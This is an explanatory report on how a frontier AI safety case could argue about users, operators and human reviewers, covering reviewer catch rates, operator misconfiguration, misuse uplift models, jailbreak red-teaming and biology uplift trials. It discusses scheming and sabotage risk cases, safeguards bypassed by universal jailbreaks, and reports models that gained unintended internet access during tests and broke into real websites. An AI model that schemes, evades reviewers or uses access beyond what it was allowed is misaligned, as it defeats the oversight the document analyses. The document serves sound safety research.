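# What a User and Operator Module of a Frontier AI Safety Case Could Contain

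## What a safety case is and which people it depends on

A safety case is an argument, set out step by step and backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a given setting. The company that builds or runs the system usually writes it before a major decision, such as whether to start up a reactor or sell a product, and a regulator or some other outsider decides whether the argument holds. The British nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces its spread to offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, to the railways after two disasters in the late 1980s, and most recently to high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

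Safety cases are new to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two companies that train such models, include safety cases in their safety frameworks, which are their policies for assessing and limiting the risks of what they build. Researchers, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, have also published sketches of safety cases for particular risks, though Feakins and colleagues think this work differs greatly from practice in older industries. Most of it concerns what a model can do. The institute has argued that safety cases should cover more than the technical system, and much of what lies outside that system is people.

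### Claims, arguments and evidence

A factory press closes with great force on a piece of metal, and the worker who feeds it has to put their hands where it closes. One common protection, described in the ILO Encyclopaedia, is a pair of controls that the worker must hold down with both hands before the press will move, which keeps both hands out of the danger zone.

Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, works through an argument about the control system of a press. The top claim is that the control logic has no faults. Kelly supports it by claiming that the logic meets every safety requirement and that it leaves out every dangerous behaviour the engineers identified. Neither of these can be tested directly, so Kelly breaks them into smaller claims that can. These are that the press halts if a control jams in the "on" position, that the stroke aborts if the worker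 lets go before the press reaches the point of no return, and that the press closes unexpectedly only if a component has failed. The evidence for the last claim is a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident, together with the results of tests aimed at that hazard.

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that the author must show to be true, the evidence is a test result or analysis, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Authors tend to neglect the argument. Kelly reviewed a number of industrial safety cases, found that many contained hundreds of pages of fault trees and tables with little explanation of how they related to safety, and concluded that a company can have a document called the Safety Case without the argument that a safety case requires.

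The definition also asks only that a system be "safe enough", because nobody can reach absolute safety, so the author has to say what level of risk is tolerable. It limits the claim to "a given setting" because almost anything is dangerous in the wrong one; Kelly invites the reader to try arguing that a house brick is safe. For the press, the setting includes everyone who installs, maintains and works it. Machine Design's *Inadequate Punch-Press Safety Measures Cost Operator Her Fingers* describes an accident in which the manuals were missing and the air supply was unfiltered, although the maker's literature called for clean, filtered air. The dirt may have clogged a part of the safety mechanism. Investigators also blamed the design, since nothing protected that mechanism from slipping out of alignment. Anyone who argues that such a press is safe is therefore also making claims, perhaps unknowingly,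 about the people who connect its air supply and consult its manuals.

Safety cases are popular, but it is uncertain whether they prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues favour them but concede that robust evidence of their effect as a regulatory approach is lacking. They also concede that safety cases can become mere paperwork, as the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan found. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reports that practitioners mostly consider them effective, which is weaker evidence than a measured drop in accidents would be.

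### Modules

Few large safety cases have a single author. Kelly's *Managing Complex Safety Cases* gives the example of British rail travel, where the companies that run the track, the trains and the stations each submit their own case. A train company's case has to make assumptions about the track. Authors handle this by writing each part as a module, a self-contained piece that supports certain claims for the rest of the case and states what it assumes about the other parts.

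Kelly suggests that safety case authors write down both sides of this exchange and, when a claim that one module supports matches a claim that another needs, record the match as a contract. A team can then replace the tests or reasoning inside its own module without reopening the whole case, as long as the module still supports the claim in the contract. The settings must also match, so a claim about trained staff can't support a module that is based on use by the general public.

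A user and operator module would be the part of an AI safety case that deals with people. It might support the claim that reviewers stop nearly all the dangerous actions an AI system proposes. Its assumptions about how often the system proposes such actions, and how hard they are to recognise, would come from the modules about the model. Kelly's warning about objectives that no module covers applies here. For example, the team that tests the model might leave subtle errors to the reviewers, while the team that studies the reviewers assumes that testing has removed them. Each module may then look sound even though neither contains any argument about subtle errors.

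Air traffic management has a separate document for the human side of a project, called the Human Factors Case. *The Human Factors Case* (Mellett and Nendick, 2007) explicitly distinguishes this document from the human factors part of a safety case, though the document's findings can inform a safety case.

### Users, operators and human reviewers

Buhl and colleagues sketch what an early safety case might contain for an AI model that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is to keep the model's chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year, and the argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm. Although this argument rests on the model's limited capability, the set-up also includes a person. An AI assistant watches for suspected violations of the usage policy and passes them to a member of staff. If the developer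 later needs to rely on that arrangement, it will have to show that the member of staff reads the reports and makes good decisions.

Suppose a developer, the company that trains the model and writes the safety case, sells a coding agent to a payments firm. A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits a company's software and runs commands on its computers to finish a task. The payments firm is the operator, the business or person who builds the model into a product or workflow and sets its instructions, tools and permissions. Its technical staff decide which parts of the software the agent may change and which commands it may run without asking. An engineer at the firm who asks the agent to fix a fault in the refunds page is the user, the person who gives the model requests and receives its output. A colleague who reads the agent's changes before they reach customers is a human reviewer,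 a person whose task is to check the model's output or actions. An employee of the developer who reads conversations that an automated filter has flagged as possible misuse is also a human reviewer.

User, operator and reviewer are roles, and one person can hold more than one. Before deleting a folder, the agent may show the engineer a permission prompt, which is a request to approve an action. The engineer who clicks "approve" is a user briefly acting as a reviewer, probably while thinking about something else. A freelancer who installs the same agent on a laptop, chooses its permissions and gives it work is both operator and user, and very likely the only reviewer. Several parties can also share a role. If the payments firm buys the agent through a software vendor that writes the standing instructions and leaves the permissions to its customers, the vendor and the firm share the operator's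 role, and a safety case would have to cover what each of them does.

### How people enter the argument

People can be a barrier that stops the system's errors. Habli and colleagues observe that engineers have usually built partial automation around human oversight and treated that oversight as a central protection. Suppose the coding agent proposes a dangerous change once in every 1,000 changes, and the reviewers' catch rate, the share of wrong or dangerous items they stop, is 90%. One dangerous change in 10,000 then gets through. At 2,000 changes a week, that is one every five weeks. A second reviewer with the same catch rate would cut this to one in 100,000, about one a year, but only if the two reviewers' misses are independent. If both miss the same errors, the second adds nothing. A developer who counts the permission prompt and the later code review as two barriers when one engineer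 has both roles is counting the same person's judgement twice.

The barrier can also be weaker in practice than on paper. Habli and colleagues mention workplaces where staff do not feel safe to disagree with the AI, a problem that no test of their skill would reveal. They also describe hospital nurses who should have a written prescription before they start a drip. In an emergency, the nurses may start on a doctor's spoken instruction and get the prescription later, often for good reason. The payments firm may likewise require a second person to read every change but skip this check the night before a release. A safety case that cites the firm's rule would then describe a check that does not always happen.

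People can also be the source of the harm. Kelly mentions sabotage as something a safety case might place outside its scope, which may be reasonable for a factory press. The developer of a general-purpose model can hardly exclude deliberate misuse, because it is among the main dangers that frontier safety cases address. Habli and colleagues point out that a model able to help a non-expert make a known biological threat does no harm on its own. Someone has to want the harm and have the materials to cause it, so a claim about misuse is partly a claim about who might attempt it and what they could do with the model's help. Operators can also cause harm without ill will through misconfiguration, as with the unfiltered air hose. The payments firm's staff might give the agent the password to the live customer database instead of a test copy, or switch off the permission prompts because engineers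 found them tiresome.

Finally, relying on the system can hurt people. The engineer asks whether a piece of borrowed code is secure, the agent wrongly says it is, and the engineer uses it. Overreliance means accepting AI output or advice that the person should have rejected. At the payments firm a colleague may still catch the mistake, but the freelancer has no colleague to do so, and neither does someone who asks a chatbot whether a chest pain can wait until Monday. Habli and colleagues also list under-reliance as a concern. It can be just as harmful, because an engineer who has learned to ignore the agent's warnings will also ignore the correct ones.

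A cautious author of the module should assume that people are tired, hurried and not very expert when treating them as a barrier, but patient and skilled when treating them as possible attackers. The same study of how well people work with a model can therefore be reassuring for one claim and alarming for another, and an average over all participants may be the wrong number to use for either.

### Terms from the experiments

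Much of the evidence about people comes from experiments, and reading it requires a few statistical terms. In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance which participants receive the thing under test, such as access to a model, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance. The control group is the participants who do not receive it, and their results indicate what would have happened without it. A confidence interval is a range around a measured result, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%.

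The width of that range can decide whether a claim holds. If researchers plant 50 errors in a batch of code and reviewers catch 45, the measured catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%. That is too wide to support an argument that needs a rate of at least 85%. With 500 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval narrows to roughly 87% to 92%, which would be enough. Both intervals account only for chance, so if the planted errors were easier to spot than the agent's real errors, the catch rate at the payments firm could be well below either interval.

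## The claims a user and operator module would make

No developer appears to have published a user and operator module. The closest published documents are about models, and claims about people appear in them mostly as assumptions. Google DeepMind has published an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. One step in that argument depends on how well people would oversee the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which assesses the chance that its models contribute to a catastrophe, has chapters on sabotage by the model, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, but none on users or operators.

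These documents deliberately leave out everyday reliance. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues conclude that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by the company's models is very low but not fully negligible. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) explains that the report left out sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, because it calls for different tests and protections. The claim tree below, which no company has adopted, therefore combines pieces of these documents with sketches by outside researchers and fills the gaps by inference.

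### What makes a claim about people testable

A claim about people is testable if it states who does what, with which system, under which conditions, how well, and how sure the developer is. For the payments firm and its coding agent, such a claim might read:

> When engineers with at least a year at the firm review changes proposed by version 3 of the agent, at their usual load of 40 changes a day, they stop at least 85% of those that would expose customer data, with 95% confidence.

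Each part can fail separately. New engineers may do worse, version 4 of the agent may make subtler errors, and the same people may stop far fewer errors on a day when they have 90 changes to read.

Google DeepMind's argument shows how hard it is to judge a claim without these parts. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines the company's premise that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. The company infers from this that an AI system would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do so. But it does not say which teams will use the model, for what, or who will check the work, and "internal deployment" might extend to Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It labels its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human staff.

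They also found counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012, a bad code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Neither failure required stealth, because ordinary checks failed to stop an ordinary change.

The rate and the confidence determine how much testing a claim needs. Suppose the argument requires reviewers to miss fewer than one dangerous change in 100. Even if they catch every planted error, the test needs 299 errors to support that claim with 95% confidence, because reviewers who miss 1% of errors would have about a 5% chance of catching all 299 (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). Supporting a rate below one miss in 1,000 takes about 3,000 errors. Both numbers rise if reviewers miss even one planted error.

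Asking staff is easier, but the answers are weaker evidence. The chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February report relied partly on a survey about model use. METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. Its reasons included the survey's sample size and framing, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

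### A claim tree with four branches

The top claim is that, given how people use, supervise and misuse the system, the risk stays below the level the developer has declared tolerable. The developer would have to set every number described as "stated" before testing began.

1. Users' reliance on the system stays within stated bounds.
   - 1.1 On tasks where a wrong answer could do serious harm, users accept no more than a stated share of wrong answers.
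   - 1.2 Users act on at least a stated share of the system's correct warnings.
   - 1.3 Both rates hold after months of use, and for users who have nobody to check their work.
2. Human reviewers stop a stated share of dangerous items.
   - 2.1 Dangerous actions reach a reviewer before they take effect.
   - 2.2 Reviewers stop at least a stated share of them at the volume and speed of real work.
   - 2.3 When a reviewer raises an alarm, someone with the authority to act does so in time.
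3. Operators configure and supervise the system as the rest of the case assumes.
   - 3.1 At least a stated share of operators keep the permissions, prompts and review steps on which other claims depend.
   - 3.2 Only people who have passed a stated check can use versions with fewer safeguards.
   - 3.3 Operators report failures to the developer within a stated time.
4. Attempts at misuse stay rare, costly or detected.
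   - 4.1 No more than a stated number of people a year make a serious attempt, and they give up about as soon as the developer estimates.
   - 4.2 Getting past the safeguards costs them at least as much time as it cost the developer's testers.
   - 4.3 Staff notice new ways round the safeguards and correct them before the risk passes the tolerable level.

The part of the case about the model's errors would use the acceptance rate from the reliance branch. If the coding agent is wrong about the security of borrowed code in 2% of its answers, and engineers accept 60% of the wrong ones, then 1.2% of answers lead to a bad decision. One defeater, meaning a specific reason to doubt that a claim holds or that its evidence supports it, is that the two rates may not be independent. As the agent improves, engineers meet fewer errors and may check less, so a developer that halves the error rate cannot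 assume that it has halved the harm. An acceptance rate measured with one model might be too low for its more accurate successor.

Any argument that the model's dangerous actions rarely do damage would include the reviewers' catch rate. Barrett and colleagues give several reasons to doubt such a rate. AI systems can work faster than employees, repeat the same failure across many copies, and produce more than people can realistically read. Reviewers are also subject to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement), alert fatigue and time pressure, and the model's output may manipulate them. A catch rate measured on rested volunteers with ten items to read is weak evidence of how reviewers would perform under these conditions.

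Reviewers can also stop only what reaches them. Bowman says that for Anthropic's pilot report, staff worked out who would see each odd thing the model might do, whom that person would tell, how fast the people responsible would respond and what would happen automatically. This took conversations with hundreds of people and most of the last several months of the project. A company that does all this can still miss a good deal. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, objects that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access during tests and broke into real websites, and that the company did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted a large review.

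Any catch rate also depends on operators leaving the checks switched on. If reviewers stop 90% of dangerous actions but a fifth of operators have turned review off, the rate across all customers is 72%, assuming the agents are equally dangerous everywhere. The operator branch therefore needs to include the share of customers to which the other branches' results apply.

The developer's own account of who has access can be wrong too. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it exempts some manually vetted customers from the automated filters that block help with biological weapons. It counted a few hundred exempted users, besides a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions and government users with security clearances. It left out the contractors on its human feedback platforms, where people rate and compare model answers. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor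 chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters did not run on any traffic on these platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic conceded that many of these vendors could not have screened out even attackers in the lower of its two risk categories for biological weapons.

For misuse, the obvious defeater is a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that works on almost any request. Once somebody posts one online, the hours that testers spent looking for a way in don't indicate how much effort the next person needs. This branch would give the rest of the case an estimate of the harm that the model adds, to compare with the tolerable level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) is the fullest published example of how to produce that estimate.

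### From testers' hours to an estimate of harm

Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer whose AI assistant, without safeguards, would give real help to someone attempting large-scale harm. Since the developer cannot argue that the model is incapable, it has to argue that its safeguards against misuse make the help too difficult to get. It considers only attempts that take more than two weeks, made by novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The safeguards are training the model to refuse, filters on requests and answers, identity checks, account bans, cash rewards for reported jailbreaks, and daily updates to fix the vulnerabilities that people find.

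A safeguard evaluation measures how long it takes to get harmful help from the protected model. Specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests covering the help a novice might want. A red team, paid by the developer to attack its safeguards, then tries to get useful answers. Its members can word a request however they like, split it into pieces and take the requests in any order. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. Each member's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent.

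Account bans complicate this, because testers who lose accounts spend time replacing them instead of looking for jailbreaks. The developer leaves the accounts open, tells testers when it would have banned them, and adds time to their scores. A separate red team measures how much time to add by finding ways past the identity checks, and experts adjust for illegal methods that the testers cannot use. The developer then combines the curves into an estimate of E(r), the extra time a person needs to evade the safeguards for r requests.

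Whether that extra time would put anyone off depends on how patient novices are. The developer answers this with an uplift model, where uplift means how much better people perform a task with the AI model than without it, here expressed as added harm. It needs two curves. The time-cost curve, p(t), gives the chance that an attempt succeeds if the novice spends time t on it. The willingness-to-pay distribution, f(t), describes how long novices are prepared to keep going, so the payment is in time. With a attempts a year, and average damage D from each success, the expected harm per year is

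R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over patient and impatient novices. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the uplift. Only the time-cost curve changes between the two. (Clymer and colleagues print the unprotected assistant's curve in their formula for the world without an assistant. This looks like a slip, since they define a separate curve for that case.)

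The developer gets the safeguarded curve by stretching the unprotected one. A novice who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to get r answers from the unprotected assistant. With safeguards, reaching the same point takes E(r) days longer, so

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

where "pre" and "post" mean before and after the developer adds safeguards.

Some invented figures show how the parts interact. Suppose that ten novices a year make an attempt, that each success kills 1,000 people, and that every day of useful work with the safeguarded assistant requires two more days of evading the safeguards. Nine months with safeguards then achieve as much as three months without them. One month achieves only ten days of useful work, less than the two weeks that any success requires.

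| Time the novice spends | Share of novices | Chance of success, no assistant | Chance of success, unprotected assistant | Chance of success, safeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 9 months | 10% | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| Expected deaths a year | | 8 | 86 | 13 |

The unprotected assistant adds 78 expected deaths a year and the safeguarded one adds five. If 20% of novices instead of 10% were willing to spend nine months, and fewer stopped after one month, the safeguarded assistant would add ten, even with no change to the model or its safeguards.

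Safeguards that hold on the day of release may fail later. Clymer and colleagues therefore simulate a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears and novices who are partway through an attempt start to progress faster. In their example run, the risk takes three months to pass the tolerable level. A developer that can improve its safeguards or restrict access within one month of spotting the problem has time to spare.

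### The people in the misuse example

The evasion times are useful only if the red team is at least as good at evasion as the novices. Clymer and colleagues claim that its members are more competent on average, have similar resources and want to succeed. As evidence, they say that the developer recruits contractors with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them a bonus for success and drops those who fall far behind. It also excludes anyone who owns shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer not to find weaknesses.

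Comparing averages is a weak point because a good red team can beat the typical novice and still miss a trick that one user among millions finds and posts online. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by keeping the red team at work after release, with permission to search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets. Anthropic similarly has averaged more than 100 active hackers a month in its bounty programme since May 2025, pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and hires firms to look for jailbreaks on the dark web. It also admits to uncertainty about the skill of the attackers it has in mind, on which the comparison also depends.

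The test requests must also resemble what novices would really ask, and Clymer and colleagues offer only expert assessment as evidence of this. They build in a margin, since a tester can start with the easiest requests while a novice needs answers in the order the project demands. This margin does not help if the experts have overlooked a route to harm, and Clymer and colleagues concede that good coverage is difficult where many routes exist. For such cases, they suggest testing requests that are unusually easy or close to harmless uses, because someone who cannot get those answered will probably not get the others answered.

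Anthropic's bounty programme uses eight biological questions. The company assumes a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks if not months, and says it would be less confident in its safeguards if a short exchange were enough. Uplift trials, which randomise access to a model, can provide evidence of how much the model helps novices.

Clymer and colleagues' only support for the claim that staff correct problems within a month is the developer's policy of doing so. They call the month arbitrary, a placeholder for the developer's own cautious estimate, and recommend in a footnote that developers rehearse their response before release. Timed rehearsals would give evidence of what staff can do, which a statement of policy does not. The month also starts only when someone identifies the problem, so it doesn't limit how long a problem can go unnoticed. Anthropic's contractor traffic went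 unfiltered for eleven months, and a red team that attacked only the public product would probably never have found the gap.

The least visible claims about people are in the numbers a and f(t), which come from surveys of threat experts. Clymer and colleagues use the same values whether or not the assistant exists, and they assume that news of a jailbreak does not bring in more attackers. But a helpful assistant might tempt someone who would not otherwise have started, or encourage someone who was about to give up. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false and say a developer can compensate with cautious values. Here that would mean assuming more attempts in the world with the assistant, but the example includes no way to measure how many more.

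The calculation may overstate the risk in one respect. The safeguards include a person who reviews the worst incidents and reports users to the authorities, but the uplift model leaves out the effect of this because it includes only the time that safeguards add.

Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They warn that adding too many cautious assumptions can cause false alarms that burden companies. They also limit the approach to harms that take days or weeks of help from the assistant, since a developer with a month to respond cannot stop an attack that needs only a few answers.

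### Objections to safety cases for frontier AI

The example begins once the assistant exists, and Feakins and colleagues criticize frontier safety cases in general for starting this late. In older industries, the safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of the decisions they made throughout its development, and test flights are one step among many. Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers instead argue that a finished model is safe because nobody has found a problem with it, which can turn the case into "paper safety", an exercise in approving what the company has already decided. They add that researchers justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in nuclear power and aviation, and that this justification fails if researchers abandon those industries' methods.

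Part of the objection does not apply to Clymer and colleagues, who keep testing after release and describe the case as a continuing process. But they take the dangerous capability as given, whereas Feakins and colleagues would also want evidence about earlier decisions, such as whether to remove dangerous material from the training data.

The whole-life view matters even more for claims about people, because people change while the model stays the same. Experienced reviewers leave, and a team that used to read 40 changes a day gets 90. Feakins and colleagues also reject the idea, which they find in earlier work on frontier safety cases, that arguments about organisational culture matter only for less capable systems. They suggest that safe organisations matter more when models are more capable. Barrett and colleagues ask developers to justify how long a safety case remains valid and say what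 observation would make it invalid. For the payments firm's catch rate, that observation might be a new version of the agent, a heavier workload or a drop in the share of planted errors that engineers find.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that writing a safety case improves anyone's judgement. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he argues that writing one puts researchers in the position of defending the model. He thinks the company would very likely go ahead even if the researchers could not make a good case, and that it would press them to make the case look as good as possible. He would rather companies published risk reports that collect evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with employees, and had them reviewed by experts without a conflict of interest.

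The main reply, which Greenblatt himself considers, is that the developer should bear the burden of proof. If companies only have to report evidence of danger, they can avoid looking for it, and the lack of evidence then looks like permission to proceed. Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof, but he expects that requiring safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and that pointing out their faults would not be enough to trigger strong action. He would accept a safety case as one part of a risk report, where others can criticise it.

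Feakins and colleagues interpret Greenblatt as making the same complaint they do, since a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development. Such a safety case would satisfy his wish for evidence but not his worry about motives, because a company with a product to sell would be gathering the evidence at every stage.

Anthropic's experience gives some support to both sides. Bowman recounts that staff spent about six months on the pilot report and, in arguing for safety, found a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered for two or three of the nine routes to catastrophe under study. Yet Anthropic called the document a risk report because its methods fell short of the rigour people in other fields expect of a safety case. An internal team and METR each wrote a critique that disputed details but accepted the conclusion.

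The change of name does not remove the temptation to argue for safety. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports but came to value them for how much the company discloses. He still complains that at several points in the August report, Anthropic concedes an objection and then leaves its conclusion unchanged.

Barrett and colleagues tried a more direct remedy, the counter-case, which is a structured argument that a safety case does not justify deployment. They wrote three against Google DeepMind's safety case, including one on its reliance on human oversight. For the claim tree, someone independent would build the best evidence-based argument that reviewers miss subtle errors or that operators switch off the prompts. This need not take much work, since six people working part-time completed the whole review in about four person-months. Making sure that the result affects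 a decision is harder. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used its safety case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research.

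## Uplift trials: does a model help novices do dangerous work

Any estimate of the harm from misuse depends on how much the model raises a novice's chance of success. An uplift trial measures this by giving the same task to people with the model and people with only ordinary tools. Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so the task is always a harmless substitute. The safety case therefore has to argue that people who do better at the substitute would also do better at the real task.

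Most of the first trials involved no laboratory work. In 2024, OpenAI and the research organisation RAND published studies in which participants drew up plans or searched for information. According to a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), early controlled studies found little evidence that general-purpose models gave people much more biological capability than the internet already did. Some researchers have since run longer trials, and a few have run trials in laboratories.

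### Designing a trial

A trial's result depends heavily on whom the researchers call a novice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the techniques tested. Most were undergraduates and half studied a biological subject, so many knew some theory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, relied on participants' own accounts of their background. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a biology laboratory.

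The control group can usually use the internet but not AI, which is harder to arrange now that search engines answer questions with AI. Hong and colleagues used firewalls to block chatbots and AI search summaries. They let the control group read discussion forums but not post on them, and blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask a friend for help.

Researchers also have to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. Hong and colleagues turned the automated safety filters off, so their trial estimates what someone could do after getting past the filters, which is the starting point of the misuse calculation. Zhang and colleagues left the ordinary safeguards on, which makes it harder to tell whether a model cannot help or refuses to.

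Finally, a trial needs a way to judge success. A laboratory task allows an objective test, such as whether the cells are alive. Experts have to grade a written plan against a marking scheme, and they can be wrong about what would work.

| | Hong and colleagues | Romero-Severson and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153, mostly undergraduates | 10 laboratory employees | 57, of whom 47 had a science or engineering background |
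| Work | Laboratory tasks over eight weeks | One laboratory task of about three days, with two attempts | Biology questions and computer tasks, up to 13 hours each |
| AI for the model group | Leading models from three companies, filters off | ChatGPT o1 | Leading models from several companies, safeguards on |
| Test of success | Laboratory measurements, assessors unaware of the group | Bacterial growth, then a chemical test | Answer keys and automated scoring |

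### Eight weeks at the bench

Between June and August 2025, the participants in Hong and colleagues' trial worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. They received goals, a stocked laboratory and safety training, but no instructions for the tasks, and had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. The 77 people in the model group could use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the 76 in the control group could use only the internet.

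Before the trial began, the researchers chose one main measure, whether a participant completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four participants with the models did so (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The ratio between these rates has a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

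The interval is this wide because the work was much harder than expected and few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the control group and 40% of the model group to succeed, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

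The models helped most clearly with growing cells. In the model group 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of the control group. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the models' favour about 6% of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, which meets the standard. This comparison is a little less trustworthy, because the people who stay in a trial may not be as evenly balanced between groups as those randomised at the start. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner.

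Because the data were sparse, Hong and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all five tasks, allowing for differences in task difficulty and participant ability. They did this after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they chose in advance. They estimate that AI assistance multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval, the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the model, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. A developer who needs a cautious number for a safety case would use the upper end, 2.62, and note that it describes models from mid-2025.

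The number of completed tasks doesn't show how far people got on the tasks they didn't finish. When the researchers divided the later tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that the models helped people progress. Someone who is further along after eight weeks may well finish by week sixteen, and patient novices have a large influence on the expected harm in the misuse calculation. But the trial stopped at eight weeks, so nobody knows whether the model group would have gone on to complete more sequences than the control group.

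Between the second week and the eighth, participants who had the models came to see them as less helpful, while those without them grew more convinced that a model would have been useful. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models could give good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often gave wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. The model group placed its first orders for materials sooner than the control group and was about as likely to order the right ones.

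The pilot at Los Alamos gave a more favourable result for AI but is far too small to rely on. Romero-Severson and colleagues gave five people ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and five people only the internet, and asked them to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT finished, against one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about one time in four. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had finished, and a chemical test confirmed the protein for three with ChatGPT and two without. Staff helped volunteers who were stuck, which probably raised the scores of both groups.

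Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy, since a trial can detect little uplift if most people succeed without AI. They recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can finish. Hong and colleagues' task was so hard that there was almost nothing to compare, with four successes in one group and five in the other.

The Los Alamos researchers would rather give up on statistical significance and record in detail where people go wrong. Those records would help a developer decide which kinds of assistance to restrict. But a safety case that has to put an upper limit on uplift still needs a trial with enough participants to calculate one.

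### Larger gains on a screen

Zhang and colleagues found much more uplift when novices worked on a computer. Their participants attempted questions and programming tasks from eight sets of biology tests, with or without AI models. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between the two conditions, and the other 47 each stayed in one.

The researchers report that novices with the models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold. On a test of practical virology problems, novices with the models scored 0.277 and those without scored 0.051. Experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes a question and no AI, scored 0.222. Novices with the models beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert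 scores.

The model group showed no gain on a long virology design task, scoring 0.534 against the control group's 0.582. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the paper on which the task was based. If so, much of the model's help on other tasks may have been in finding the right source. The researchers also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others.

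Models working alone often scored higher than novices using models. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 0.492 and novices with models scored 0.253. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, where novices with models scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. That result is weak evidence that people add to the model's own ability, because a few participants found the questions posted in full online and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early.

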